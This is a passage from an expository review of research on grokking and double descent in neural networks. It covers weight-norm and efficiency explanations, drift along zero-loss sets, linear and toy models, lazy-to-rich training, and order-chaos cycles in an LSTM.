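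Ungrokking is the stronger result, because the theory predicted both the effect and that it would not depend on weight decay. But the critical size also depends on where training starts. Networks trained from random weights reached a test accuracy of about 0.7 with about 2,000 examples, while networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size "an oversimplified concept".

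This gap matters for the claim that networks move between regions of solutions, because if efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point would make no difference after enough training. Varma and colleagues also found that, on the same small datasets, networks that started from a generalising solution ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. The optimiser evidently ends up in different regions depending on where it starts, or takes so long to leave one of them that the difference looks permanent.

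### Weight norm and learning speed

Measurements of the weights mostly agree with the efficiency account, at least in runs with weight decay. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracks the weight norm in 20 runs, 14 of which had a real delay between memorising and generalising. In all 14, the norm was lower when the network generalised than when it finished memorising. The norm at the end of memorisation did not predict how long generalisation would take, but runs in which the norm shrank faster generalised sooner.

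Other runs show that grokking does not require a shrinking norm. *Two Speeds of Learning* cites a network that grokked modular addition without weight decay while its norm increased. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) mentions similar behaviour on handwritten digits and film reviews. The researcher who found it concluded that the norm accompanies grokking but does not cause it. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation does not fully account for grokking without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why weaker weight decay slows grokking without always preventing it, but they did not test the idea.

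The type of regularisation matters too. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, and some of those networks grokked. No network grokked when they instead penalised the sum of the absolute values of the weights, although this penalty also favours small weights. They guess that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, while the Fourier method needs many.

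*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) suggests that the total norm may be the wrong quantity to measure. It compares rules for updating the weights of networks that learn modular addition. Standard backpropagation led to grokking. Networks trained with feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through fixed random connections, or with a rule that uses only the sign of each gradient, fitted the training set but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. Some directions in weight space barely affect the outputs on the training set, and weight decay normally shrinks the weights along them. An update rule that does not follow the gradient of the loss can keep these weights large. In nine set-ups with three runs each, their size at the end of training separated the networks that grokked from those that did not, without overlap. However, a measurement at the end of training cannot show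 whether the large weights prevented generalisation.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) more directly tests the other part of the explanation, that memorising is faster. It measures the two speeds on separate tasks. Memorisation time is the number of epochs a transformer needs to fit random labels, and generalisation time is the number it needs to reach 99% test accuracy on modular division. Song and Ye matched the two datasets for the amount of information in their labels. If the two processes compete, a delay should appear only in models that memorise faster than they generalise.

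Larger models memorised much faster. Song and Ye estimated that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per weight, and found that memorisation time depends on the fraction f of this capacity that the labels take up:

memorisation time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f) epochs

Labels that filled a tenth of a model's capacity took about 37 epochs to memorise, while labels that filled half of it took about 3,100. As model size increased, generalisation time fell less steeply than memorisation time, so the two curves crossed. Models well below the crossing point generalised without delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. The model size at which every run showed a delay rose and fell with the crossing point, but with a systematic offset.

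Song and Ye extended the fitted curves to larger tables and predicted that no model size would grok consistently above a prime of about 168. At primes 197 and 199, no size they tried showed delayed generalisation in all ten runs. This supports a race between memorisation and generalisation, but it does not measure the two separately. Song and Ye point out that a network may also memorise while it learns division, so generalisation time partly reflects the competition it is supposed to explain.

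### Three patterns and one phenomenon

Davies and colleagues extend the competition view to double descent. They describe a network as a set of patterns, each of which classifies some share of the training examples correctly. At time t, pattern i gets a training example right with probability

p_i(t) = γ_i / (1 + e^(−α_i (t − b_i)))

This S-shaped curve rises from near zero to a maximum of γ_i. Its steepness is α_i, and it reaches half its maximum at time b_i. The network gets a training example right if any pattern does, so

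training accuracy = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3) …

Each pattern also has a fixed generalisation score between 0 and 1. If several patterns fit an example, the model averages their scores to obtain test accuracy, unless one is "preferred", in which case it uses only that pattern's score. Preference stands for whatever makes training favour one solution, a factor Varma and colleagues later identified as efficiency.

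Three patterns are enough to produce both double descent and grokking. The network first learns a heuristic that generalises well, then an overfitting pattern that does not, and much later a slow pattern that generalises well and is preferred. Suppose their generalisation scores are 1, 0 and 1, and the overfitting pattern eventually fits every training example. If the heuristic covers at most 60% of examples and the slow pattern at most 80%, test accuracy rises to 60%, falls to 30%, and then climbs to 86%, which is double descent in test error. Changing only these two maximum values, to 2% and 100%, produces grokking, with test accuracy going from 2% to 1% and then to 100%.

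The 2% figure resembles the small early bump on the division task, where the heuristic is the rule for dividing zero. This is the best evidence for the model, because Davies and colleagues identified a pattern of the kind it requires. Otherwise, the model describes these curves without explaining them. The learning times, generalisation scores and preferred pattern are all inputs, and enough S-shaped curves could reproduce almost any test-accuracy curve. The model also gives only accuracy, so it cannot account for the large rise in test loss.

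Weight decay affects double descent and grokking differently, which is a problem for the claim that they are one phenomenon. In double descent, strong weight decay can stop the network from ever learning its slow features, which removes the second fall in test loss. In grokking, weight decay makes test loss fall sooner. Davies and colleagues acknowledge this difference and speculate that weight decay in grokking hinders memorisation, which lets the better pattern develop sooner. The model fits both effects, but only because it does not specify which patterns weight decay holds back.

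### Representation and readout

*Two Speeds of Learning* tests what happens inside the network in both cases. It divides a network into an encoder, which turns each input x into a list of numbers φ(x), and a readout, the final layer of weights W that turns those numbers into scores:

f(x) = W φ(x)

The encoder's output is called the representation. A good representation groups inputs by their correct answer, so that a simple readout works on unseen examples as well. Four sets of measurements track the two parts:

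- The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions in which the classes usually remain separable after a random projection of the representation. Lower is better.
- Geometric measures describe how spread out each class is and how closely different classes line up with one another.
- A linear probe is a new readout trained on the frozen representation. If it does better than the network's own readout, the fault lies in the readout.
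- Kernel alignment compares the similarity of representations with the similarity of labels. When it is high, a new readout would start to learn the labels quickly.

The study covers modular addition, permutations of five objects, and a task in which the answer depends on three of 40 binary inputs. In all three tasks, the critical dimension fell gradually, starting before test accuracy began to rise. On training examples, 20–80% of the total drop came before that point, and on test examples, 5–50% did. This is evidence against the strict "lazy-to-rich" explanation, in which the network first fits the training set with nearly fixed features and only later changes them. The low end of the range for test examples is weak evidence, though, since 5% is close to zero.

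During the delay, kernel alignment was much higher on training examples than on test examples. This gap was usually widest between the end of memorisation and the start of generalisation, then shrank as the network generalised. The gap was much smaller in versions of the same tasks without grokking. The readout therefore adapts to the training examples before the representation is good enough to support a readout that generalises. This resembles the competition between components, but the representation and the readout work in series, and the readout can serve memorisation and generalisation at once.

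The double descent experiments used ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with no weight decay and with 0%, 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. While test accuracy fell, the critical dimension rose and kernel alignment dropped, so the representation was getting worse. Linear probes also did better than the network's own readout, which fits Stephenson and Lee's finding that training the last layer to completion removed the double descent. Later, as test accuracy recovered, alignment with the wrong labels overtook alignment with the correct ones. With no wrong labels, neither the double descent nor these warning signs appeared.

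These results support only part of the claim by Davies and colleagues. In both phenomena, parts of the network learn at different speeds, and the readout fits the training set in a way that does not generalise to unseen examples. But the representation improves steadily before grokking and deteriorates before the recovery in double descent. Grokking on these tasks also occurs without wrong labels, whereas double descent in this network does not. A shared mechanism would have to cover both a slow improvement and a temporary decline. The study also explains the decline better than the recovery, because a readout that increasingly follows wrong labels should not by itself raise test accuracy.

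The same measurements cast doubt on one well-known example of grokking outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had produced delayed generalisation on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by starting with unusually large weights and using only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. *Two Speeds of Learning* finds that the representation got worse during the delay and that final test accuracy was only about 80%, compared with nearly 98% for a standard older method. With ordinary starting weights and 10,000 images, the delay disappeared. The study calls this case spurious. Its accuracy curves still look like delayed generalisation, so such curves are not enough to tell whether a network is slowly building a good representation or recovering from a bad start.

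### Features for single examples

In modular addition, researchers can identify the generalising component precisely but usually treat memorisation as whatever is left over. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied a network small enough to show what memorisation looks like. Its input is a list of 10,000 numbers, each of which is zero 99.9% of the time. The network must compress the list into two numbers and then reconstruct it:

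h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the input, x′ the reconstruction, W a table of weights and b a list of constants. Two numbers cannot hold all the information in 10,000 numbers, so the network can keep only some of it.

With few training examples, the network gave each example its own direction in the two-dimensional space, and the examples formed a regular polygon. Henighan and colleagues call these datapoint features, because each responds to a single training example. With many examples, the network represented five of the 10,000 inputs, arranged in a pentagon, and largely ignored the rest. These are generalising features, because they are useful for any example that contains one of the five inputs. With intermediate numbers of examples, the arrangement was messy and average test loss had a bump.

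The bump occurs over dataset size, not training time. Each point on the curve is a separate network, as in curves over model size, and is measured here after 50,000 training steps. The bump appears even without wrong labels, since the target is the input itself. Henighan and colleagues attribute the error that acts as noise to the compression.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three regimes, although generalising features appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Changing the weight decay did not move this threshold, which agrees with what Varma and colleagues found for the critical dataset size, but changing how often each input was non-zero did move it. Generalising features appeared once the training set contained each input about ten times, which suggests that the network must be trained on an input in several combinations before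 it can treat it as a separate feature. This pattern held less closely in networks with more hidden dimensions.

Another of Jermyn's experiments produced both kinds of feature in the same network. One example appeared five times in a training set of 30,000, which is large enough for the network to learn generalising features. The network represented that example alongside four generalising features, in place of the usual fifth. This did not happen with only two or three repeats. The features here compete for space in the hidden layer. Varma and colleagues mention this constraint but leave it out of their theory, which is based only on the size of the weights.

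## Movement among solutions after the training data are fitted

Varma and colleagues explain delayed generalisation by comparing the sizes of the weights that two components need. An older explanation uses only the norm of all the weights. In that explanation, weight decay keeps moving the weights after the network has fitted its training set, because they can move in many directions without raising the training loss.

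### Weight norm as a clock

Liu and colleagues produced the L-shaped training loss curve and U-shaped test loss curve in *Omnigrok* by fixing the weight norm, lowering the training loss as far as they could at that norm, and measuring both losses. They repeated this for many norms. The test loss is lowest at an intermediate norm, w_c.

Suppose training starts at a norm w_0 well above w_c. The network quickly reaches a nearby solution that fits the training set but fails on unseen examples. Weight decay of strength λ then shrinks the norm as w_0 e^(−λt), so the norm reaches w_c at time

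t = ln(w_0/w_c) / λ

Halving the weight decay therefore doubles the delay. Liu and colleagues checked this with a small network trained to imitate another network of the same design from 100 examples. When its initial weights were twice the normal size, it did not generalise without weight decay, generalised slowly with λ = 0.03, and generalised much faster with λ = 1. Changing λ did not affect how long it took to fit the training set, but the time it took to generalise was inversely proportional to λ. With initial weights of half the normal size, it generalised quickly whatever the weight decay.

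On arithmetic tasks, networks show the delay even with normal initial weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, which pushes the weight norm well above its starting value before it falls again. When they kept the norm small throughout training, the delay almost disappeared. The U-shaped curve can also explain a rise in test loss on these tasks, because a growing norm moves the network up the right-hand side of the U. In a network that starts with oversized weights, the curve explains only the delay.

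*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tests the formula on arithmetic with p = 97, using eight strengths of weight decay and ten runs at each. At every strength from 0.1 to 1.0, all ten runs generalised, after about 12,700 steps on average at 0.1 and 2,100 at 1.0. If the formula were exact, the delay multiplied by λ and divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the squared norms before and after would be constant. With a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay acting alone would make that constant 500. The measured values fell from 625 at 0.1 to 434 at 1.0, so the formula is roughly right.

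The formula works less well outside this range. No run generalised at λ = 0.01, but the formula predicts a delay of about 100,000 steps, so the runs may have been too short. At λ = 2, three of the ten runs generalised after an average of about 44,000 steps, although the average squared norm was almost the same before and after, at 599 and 602. A shrinking norm is therefore unlikely to explain those three. The norm also leaves out the direction of the weights, so two networks with the same norm can give completely different answers.

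### Three weights and one training example

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) shows what happens to the direction in a model small enough to draw. The model predicts w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x3, and its only training example is x = (1, 1, 1) with y = 3. The true rule is ordinary addition, with weights (1, 1, 1). Any weights that add up to 3 fit the example, so the zero-loss set is a plane, whereas the training loss in the two-direction linear example had a single minimum.

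Suppose the weights start at (0, −2, −1). The gradient is the same for all three weights, so fitting the example raises each by 2, to (2, 0, 1). A small amount of weight decay then moves the weights within the plane towards its point of smallest norm, (1, 1, 1).

| Stage | Weights | Squared norm | Training error | Error on (1, 0, 0) | Summed error on the three unit inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
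| Start | (0, −2, −1) | 5 | 36 | 1 | 14 |
| Halfway through fitting | (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Fitted | (2, 0, 1) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| After the drift | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the test input (1, 0, 0), the squared error goes 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a double descent. The first zero is a coincidence, because the first weight passes through 1 on its way to 2 while the model's prediction on its training example is still badly wrong. Summed over the three inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the error only falls, from 14 to 2 and then to 0. The number of descents therefore depends on the test set as well as the path through weight space, so we cannot infer from it alone how many solutions the weights have visited.

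The two stages also run at very different speeds. If the training loss is half the squared error, the average of the three weights approaches 1 at a rate of about 3, while the differences between the weights shrink at a rate of λ. With λ = 0.001, the model has almost completely fitted its example by t = 2, but the error on (1, 0, 0) does not drop below 0.01 until about t = 2,300. This delay, ln(10)/λ, has the same form as the one in *Omnigrok*.

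By the definitions used here, (2, 0, 1) is a memorising solution and (1, 1, 1) is a generalising one. The straight line between them lies in the plane, so the training loss is zero everywhere on it. The weights move from one kind of solution to the other, as the strong form of the claim requires, but there is no barrier in the training loss between the two.

### The same drift on curved surfaces

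The zero-loss set of a real network is usually curved. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) studied gradient flow on a training loss F with weight decay of strength λ. They proved that the two stages also occur when the set is curved, if λ is small enough.

Their main assumptions are that F is smooth and that, without weight decay, the weights stay bounded and so settle at some limit. They also assume that the stationary points connected to this limit form a smooth surface of minima, and that F curves upwards in every direction away from the surface.

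As λ approaches zero, the path then splits into two parts. Over any fixed length of time, the weights follow almost the same path as they would without weight decay, and they arrive at the surface. The second part takes a time of order 1/λ. If one measures time as s = λt, the weights follow

dw/ds = −P(w) w

Weight decay pulls the weights in the direction −w, and P(w) keeps only the part of that pull along the surface. The training loss cancels the rest. In the three-weight model at (2, 0, 1), P subtracts the average weight, 1, from each weight, which leaves (1, −1, 0). The weights therefore move in the direction (−1, 1, 0), straight towards (1, 1, 1).

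The norm falls steadily along this path, but on a curved surface the weights may stop at a point where the norm is only locally smallest. The result holds in the limit as weight decay approaches zero, and it excludes some common cases. ReLU networks are not smooth, and classifiers that can fit their examples perfectly under cross-entropy break the second assumption, because without weight decay their weights never stop growing. Boursier and colleagues describe the solution surface in such tasks as lying "at infinity".

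Musat independently reached a similar conclusion for networks trained with squared error. Musat proved that the loss gradient becomes perpendicular to the zero-loss set as the weights approach it, so the gradient can hold the weights near the set but cannot push them along it. Gradient flow also limits how far the training loss can rise during the drift, because it never increases the sum of the squared error and λ times the squared norm. After the model has fitted its data, the squared error therefore cannot exceed λ times the squared norm at the moment of fitting, and the weights cannot cross a high barrier on the way to a better solution. In the three-weight model with λ = 0.001, this limit on the squared error is 0.005.

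To see whether real training follows this path, Musat trained small two-layer networks on modular addition and compared each update with the direction along the zero-loss set that lowers the norm fastest. The two were most similar while test loss fell. Musat also simulated only the first layer of a network and, after every step, set the second layer to the weights that fit the training data exactly, so training loss was zero throughout. Test accuracy on addition mod 37 stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, and the first layer developed the circular arrangement of numbers that Nanda and colleagues found. Movement along the zero-loss set is therefore enough to produce the delay and the generalising circuit in this network. The simulation does not cover cross-entropy, which most of the original experiments used.

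For deeper networks, *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a sufficient condition. If the weights stay long enough near the global minima, where the loss and its gradient are small, then a measure of the variation in each layer's predictions decays, which supports generalisation. Generalisation is delayed when this decay takes longer than fitting the data. The condition is only sufficient, so a network could also generalise late in some other way.

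### Whether a smaller norm generalises better

Boursier and colleagues stress that their theorem is about optimisation and does not by itself imply that test loss improves. In the three-weight model, for example, a true rule of (2, 0, 1) would have given the same training example, since 2 + 0 + 1 is also 3. The model would have reached the true rule when it fitted the example, and weight decay would then have raised the summed test error from 0 to 2.

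The drift helps when the rule behind the data can be represented with small weights. Boursier and colleagues illustrate this with a 20-by-20 table of numbers built from only three underlying patterns. Half of the table's entries were visible in training. Their model represents the table as a product of two smaller tables and can use up to ten patterns. By about t = 1 it had fitted the visible entries using all ten, but it did badly on the hidden ones. From about t = 100, seven of the patterns began to fade, and by t = 10,000 the model had recovered the original table. Shrinking the weights of the two smaller tables favours products with few patterns, which suited this task.

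So the outcome depends on the norm used to measure a solution's size as well as on the data. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) compares different norms. It finds that the smallest solution that fits the training data perfectly either recovers the true rule or has only trivial test accuracy, depending on the norm and on how few inputs the rule uses.

Some of the drift has no effect on test loss. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, divides the directions along the zero-loss set into those that change predictions on unseen inputs and those that change no predictions. Suppose the second and third inputs of the three-weight model were always equal, in both training and testing. Raising w2 and lowering w3 by the same amount would then never change a prediction, and weight decay could shrink the difference between the two weights, lowering the total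 norm without changing test loss. This is one reason the total norm can be a poor guide to test loss.

For linear models trained with momentum β, step size η and weight decay λ, Kim derives the number of steps that the useful part of the drift takes:

steps ≈ (1 − β)/(ηλ) × ln(initial size / tolerated size)

The sizes are those of the component that affects test predictions but not training predictions. With β = 0.9, the drift takes a tenth as many steps as without momentum if the weight penalty is included in the gradient, but momentum gives no such speed-up if the optimiser shrinks the weights in a separate operation. The formula also predicts that enlarging this component without changing any training prediction will lengthen the delay by the logarithm of the enlargement factor, and it did in a synthetic model.

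On modular addition, the measured delay grew almost exactly in proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes. This supports the idea that weight decay sets the length of the delay in these runs, but it does not show which features the network learns during that time. Kim notes that the theory cannot explain how new features form, why accuracy jumps abruptly, or why delayed generalisation occurs without weight decay.

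### A complete proof for ridge regression

A proof of delayed generalisation must show that the early solution generalises poorly, that the late one generalises well, and that the weights move from one to the other. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves all three for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights, and points out that the theorem of Boursier and colleagues proves only the third.

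Their model has more features, m, than training examples, n. The examples determine the weights only along the directions that the training inputs span. Gradient descent quickly corrects the component of the weights in those directions. The remaining component starts at random values and shrinks only by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step. Test loss stays high until this component is small. When λ is small, the time to fit the training data barely depends on it, while the time to generalise grows as 1/λ, so reducing λ can make the delay arbitrarily long.

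Xu and colleagues use 100 examples, 1,000 features, a step size of 1 and λ = 0.0001 in their experiments. For these values, their formulas give a training loss below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps and a test loss above 0.01 until at least step 12,000. The delay grows only logarithmically with the size of the initial weights.

During the delay, the model needs to learn almost nothing about the true rule to count as generalising in these experiments. Its test loss starts at about 1 and must fall below 0.01, but a model that always predicted zero would have a test loss of 0.001. The model passes the threshold by losing its random starting weights. The theorem is stronger, since it guarantees a test loss below any chosen value if there are enough training examples. It explains the delay, but Xu and colleagues do not derive a rise in test loss.

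### Linear models without weight decay

Boursier and colleagues write that, as far as they know, delayed generalisation in regression requires weight decay. Without it, a model that reaches exactly zero squared error has zero gradient, so its weights stop changing. But a training loss that looks like zero on a plot is rarely exactly zero, and a tiny gradient can move the weights a long way over enough training steps.

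Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, solved such a case exactly. A linear "student" model learns from N examples with d inputs each, labelled without noise by a linear "teacher". Let D be the difference between their weights and Σ the table of variances and correlations of the training inputs. Then

training loss = DᵀΣD

test loss = DᵀD

The test loss has this simpler form because unseen inputs vary equally in all directions. As in Stephenson and Lee's model, the student learns slowly in directions where the training inputs happen to vary little, but an error in those directions raises the test loss as much as an equal error in any other.

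The losses obey

d(test loss)/dt = −4η × training loss

The training loss cannot be negative, so the test loss never rises in this model. The model therefore explains the delay but not a hump in test loss. The same equation explains why the summed error in the three-weight example only falls during fitting. It does not apply to a single test input such as (1, 0, 0), on which the error can rise.

The delay depends mainly on the ratio r = d/N. For r below 1 and a strict standard of accuracy, it is approximately

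ln(1/(1 − √r)) / [2η(1 − √r)²]

With η = 0.01, this gives about 40 steps at r = 0.1 and about 56,000 at r = 0.9. Above r = 1, the training inputs do not span every direction, and a share 1 − 1/r of the test loss remains however long training runs. At r = 1.5, this share is a third. Weight decay can reduce the remaining loss and then sets the time scale, as in ridge regression.

Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below 0.001, so test accuracy jumps when the loss falls past that threshold, although nothing in the model changes at that moment. They conclude that the jump in this model does not mark a transition from memorising to understanding. This conclusion holds for linear regression but does not extend to modular addition, where Nanda and colleagues could observe a specific circuit forming.

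### On the edge of separability

Test loss does rise in a linear classifier that the same group studied two years later. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, use two clouds of points with opposite labels. One input coordinate identifies the label perfectly, and the other d coordinates contain only noise. If one flips the signs of the points in one cloud, the score in favour of the right answer becomes

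b + S·x

where b is the contribution of the informative coordinate, x is the noise, and S is the list of weights on it. The model can fit its training examples by increasing b, which works for every point, or by choosing S to suit the noise in these particular examples.

This set-up allows strict definitions of the two kinds of solution. Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction of the weights converges while the weights keep growing. The generalising solution is the direction in which b grows without limit relative to S. In the overfitting solution, S keeps growing in proportion to b, so some unseen points are always misclassified.

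Which solution training eventually approaches depends on whether S alone could classify every training example. In large datasets, it almost certainly can if d/N is above 1/2, and then test accuracy levels off below 100% while test loss grows forever. If d/N is below 1/2, it almost certainly can't. S then settles at a finite value while b grows as the logarithm of training time, so test accuracy approaches 100%.

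Slightly below 1/2, S can almost classify the training set on its own, so it grows very large before it settles. If the noise is strong, S also grows much faster than b, so for a time the model behaves as if it were going to overfit. Suppose the noise part of the score on unseen points reaches a standard deviation of 10 while b is only 1. Test accuracy is then 54%, and test loss has risen from 0.69 to about 3.6. When b reaches 20, with S unchanged, accuracy is 98% and test loss is about 0.09. Because b grows only logarithmically, doubling it requires roughly squaring the training time. This model explains both the delay and the rise in test loss without using weight decay.

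It also makes precise the idea that training lingers near a memorising solution. But the logistic loss of a linear model is convex, so the low-loss region is a single piece with no barriers inside. For any training set, only one of the two solutions is the limit of training, and a run near the edge heads towards the other for a long time first.

The perfect final accuracy depends on the informative coordinate being almost free of noise. When Beck and colleagues made this coordinate noisier, test accuracy did not reach 100%, and test loss rose again late in training. They conjecture that delayed generalisation in other settings also happens close to a critical point of this kind, where two solutions exchange stability. Their evidence comes from a handful of models, most of them solvable.

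### A useful feature that is expensive to learn

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, combine a similar choice between signal and noise with squared error. Each example has a label y of 1 or −1, one core feature equal to εy, and d nuisance features of pure noise. The model's prediction is

uv × (core feature) + w·(nuisance features)

The core contributes θy to this prediction, where θ = εuv. A perfect model has θ = 1 and w = 0. The test loss is the average squared error, (1 − θ)² + ‖w‖².

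One experiment has 400 examples and 360 nuisance features. That many noise features can reproduce about 90% of the variation in the training labels by chance. If θ starts small enough for the nuisance weights to settle first, they reach a squared norm of about 9, and the test loss climbs from 1 to about 10. The core grows slowly because ε is small and because the growth rate of θ is proportional to θ. As θ approaches 1, the nuisance weights shrink in proportion to 1 − θ, and the test loss falls to zero. Like logistic regression near the edge, this model shows both the rise in test loss and the delay before it falls, without weight decay.

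Here weight decay can do harm. When ε is small, u and v must be large to make θ = 1, so the true rule is expensive. With q for the share of the label variation that the nuisance features cannot reproduce, the final value of θ is

1 − λ/(εq)

or zero if this is negative. With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.1, a weight decay of only 0.001 keeps the model from ever learning the core. Reaching 95% test accuracy requires θ to be at least 0.83, and hence λ below about 0.00017. The runs of Gning and Dohmatob agree with these predictions. Their result is a direct counterexample to the idea that the solution with smaller weights is always the one that generalises.

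Generalisation is delayed further when the number of nuisance features is close to the number of examples. With 395 features and 400 examples, θ can be near 1 while leftover nuisance weights still cause errors on unseen inputs. With more features than examples and vanishing weight decay, the nuisance features can fit all the training examples, and test accuracy ends at 50%.

### From fixed features to learned features

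In the models above, the useful features are available from the start, and training only has to weight them correctly. A neural network can also change its features. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that the delay comes from this change happening late. In "lazy" training, the weights move so little, compared with their starting values w_0, that the network behaves almost like a linear model:

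f(w, x) ≈ f(w_0, x) + ∇f(w_0, x)·(w − w_0)

The gradients at the start of training act as fixed features. Training becomes "rich" when the weights have moved far enough to change these features.

Kumar and colleagues tested how this change affects test loss by training a two-layer network to compute ½(β·x)², half the square of one linear combination of D inputs. Each hidden unit's output has a linear and a quadratic term in its input h, for example h + ½h². With D = 100, the network's initial features let it learn linear functions 50 times faster than quadratic ones. The network therefore starts by fitting its training set partly with a linear function, although the target has no linear part.

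The test loss splits exactly into three terms. The first measures whether the weights have the right overall size, the second measures whether they line up with β, and the third measures the strength of the useless linear part. The third term grew first, raising the test loss. Later the weights lined up with β, the linear part shrank, and the test loss fell. These changes account for both the rise in test loss and the delay before it fell. The run used no weight decay, and its weight norm increased.

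Test loss falls later than training loss only when the number of training examples is in an intermediate range. With fixed features, the network needs on the order of D² examples to learn the target, or about 10,000 for D = 100. With learned features, it needs a number closer to D. Between these two amounts, the early solution generalises badly and the late one generalises well. With far more data, test loss falls along with training loss, without a delay.

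Kumar and colleagues also lengthened or removed the delay in the image network from *Omnigrok* and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, by adjusting only a constant that multiplies the network's output. A large constant, with a suitable change in the learning rate, keeps the network in the lazy regime for longer. In the image experiment, the initial weight norm stayed the same, so it cannot have caused the change in delay. Kumar and colleagues argue that large initial weights cause a delay because such weights also make a network lazy.

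This intervention is better evidence than a match in timing, but it does not show that the transformer's memorising solution is the one a lazy network would find. The exact split of the test loss exists only for the toy model, and Kumar and colleagues say that the effect of adaptive optimisers, which most experiments on arithmetic use, is still poorly understood. The measurements in *Two Speeds of Learning* are also evidence against the idea that a network first fits the training data and only then learns features.

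Unlike most accounts of two regions, the proposal gives a way to tell them apart without using test loss. The solutions that a fully lazy network can reach lie in a flat subspace through its starting point, spanned by the gradients of its outputs there, and the later solution lies outside it. One can measure how far the weights or the features have moved from this subspace. But that distance grows continuously during training, so the difference between a lazy region and a rich one is a matter of degree, and the training loss need not rise where the weights move from one to the other.

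## Training runs with more than two descents

Most of the solved models assume very small steps and exact arithmetic. Real training runs use larger steps and finite precision, and many use optimisers that rescale the gradient at every step. Each of these differences can add rises and falls in test loss. One can design a linear model with three descents, but only a few reports describe neural networks with more than two, and in most of those the optimiser may be the cause.

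### Eight cycles in a network trained on film reviews

In *Multiple Descents in Deep Learning as a Sequence of Order-Chaos Transitions*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM) to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each word to the next. This one had 60 numbers in its hidden state and a single output. They used 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, each cut or padded to 500 tokens, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. They trained the network for 1,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.0005 and no regularisation, using the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step for each weight separately.

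Test loss reached its lowest value at epoch 114, with a test accuracy of 88.34%, and the network then overfitted. Between epochs 500 and 1,000, test loss went through eight cycles. In each cycle, it rose for many epochs and then dropped within about one epoch. Counting the initial fall, the run has nine descents, but none of the later ones brought test loss back down to its value at epoch 114.

Accuracy barely moved during the cycles. Wei and colleagues examined 500 of the test reviews and found that the network got about 75 wrong at any time, and that the loss on these wrong answers rose and fell with the cycles. If this 15% of the reviews accounts for the whole change, a rise of 1 in the average loss means a rise of about 6.7 on each of them. The cycles are therefore mostly changes in how confident the network is when it is wrong, not repeated switches between memorising and generalising.

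### A test for order and chaos

Wei and colleagues propose an explanation from the physics of systems that apply the same rule repeatedly. After each epoch, they gave the network a review followed by about 1,100 steps of blank input. They repeated this with a little random noise added to the hidden state just after the review, and measured the distance between the two final hidden states. The network is in an ordered phase if the two states end up together, and in a chaotic phase if they stay apart.

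In the simplest case, the hidden state is a single number that the network multiplies by w at each step. Over 1,100 steps, a small disturbance shrinks about 60,000-fold if w = 0.99 and grows about 57,000-fold if w = 1.01. In an LSTM the hidden values have an upper limit, so the growth eventually stops.

In each cycle, the separation and the test loss grew together, then dropped in the same epoch. The best epoch, 114, was also when the network first went from order to chaos. Two other measures agreed: whether different reviews led to the same final state, and the Lyapunov exponent, which is the average rate at which nearby states separate.

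Near epoch 650, however, test loss had a smaller sudden drop, and none of the three measures changed. Wei and colleagues found that the hidden states from before and after this drop behaved differently for the first few hundred steps, then settled into order in both cases. They call this transient chaos. This is plausible, but it also shows a weakness of the test. The network outputs its answer at the end of the review, while the test measures the hidden states over a thousand steps later, on input that the network never has to classify.

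The match was looser in two other runs with different random seeds. The best epochs, 190 and 120, again came at the first transition to chaos. But at the end of each cycle the logarithm of the separation fell only to about −8, whereas in the main run it reached −15, the minimum that indicates order. Wei and colleagues suggest that the ordered phases were too short to catch with one measurement per epoch. They may be right, but because those phases were not measured, they can't count as evidence for the theory.

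They attribute the repeated transitions to growing weights. Some simple equations behave in a similar way, such as

k(t) = r k(t−1) [1 − tanh k(t−1)]

As r increases, this system goes from order to chaos, with narrow windows of order at higher values of r. The first transition is the slowest, which would give training the most time to find good weights there. They describe the resemblance as phenomenological and note that similar studies of networks without a recurrent hidden state found no clear multiple descents.

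### Whether a change in dynamics is a change of region

The boundary between order and chaos in weight space is defined without reference to test loss. In the one-number example, moving w from 0.99 to 1.01 crosses this boundary, and the training loss need not rise along the way. A small, smooth change in the weights can therefore cause a sudden change in long-run behaviour.

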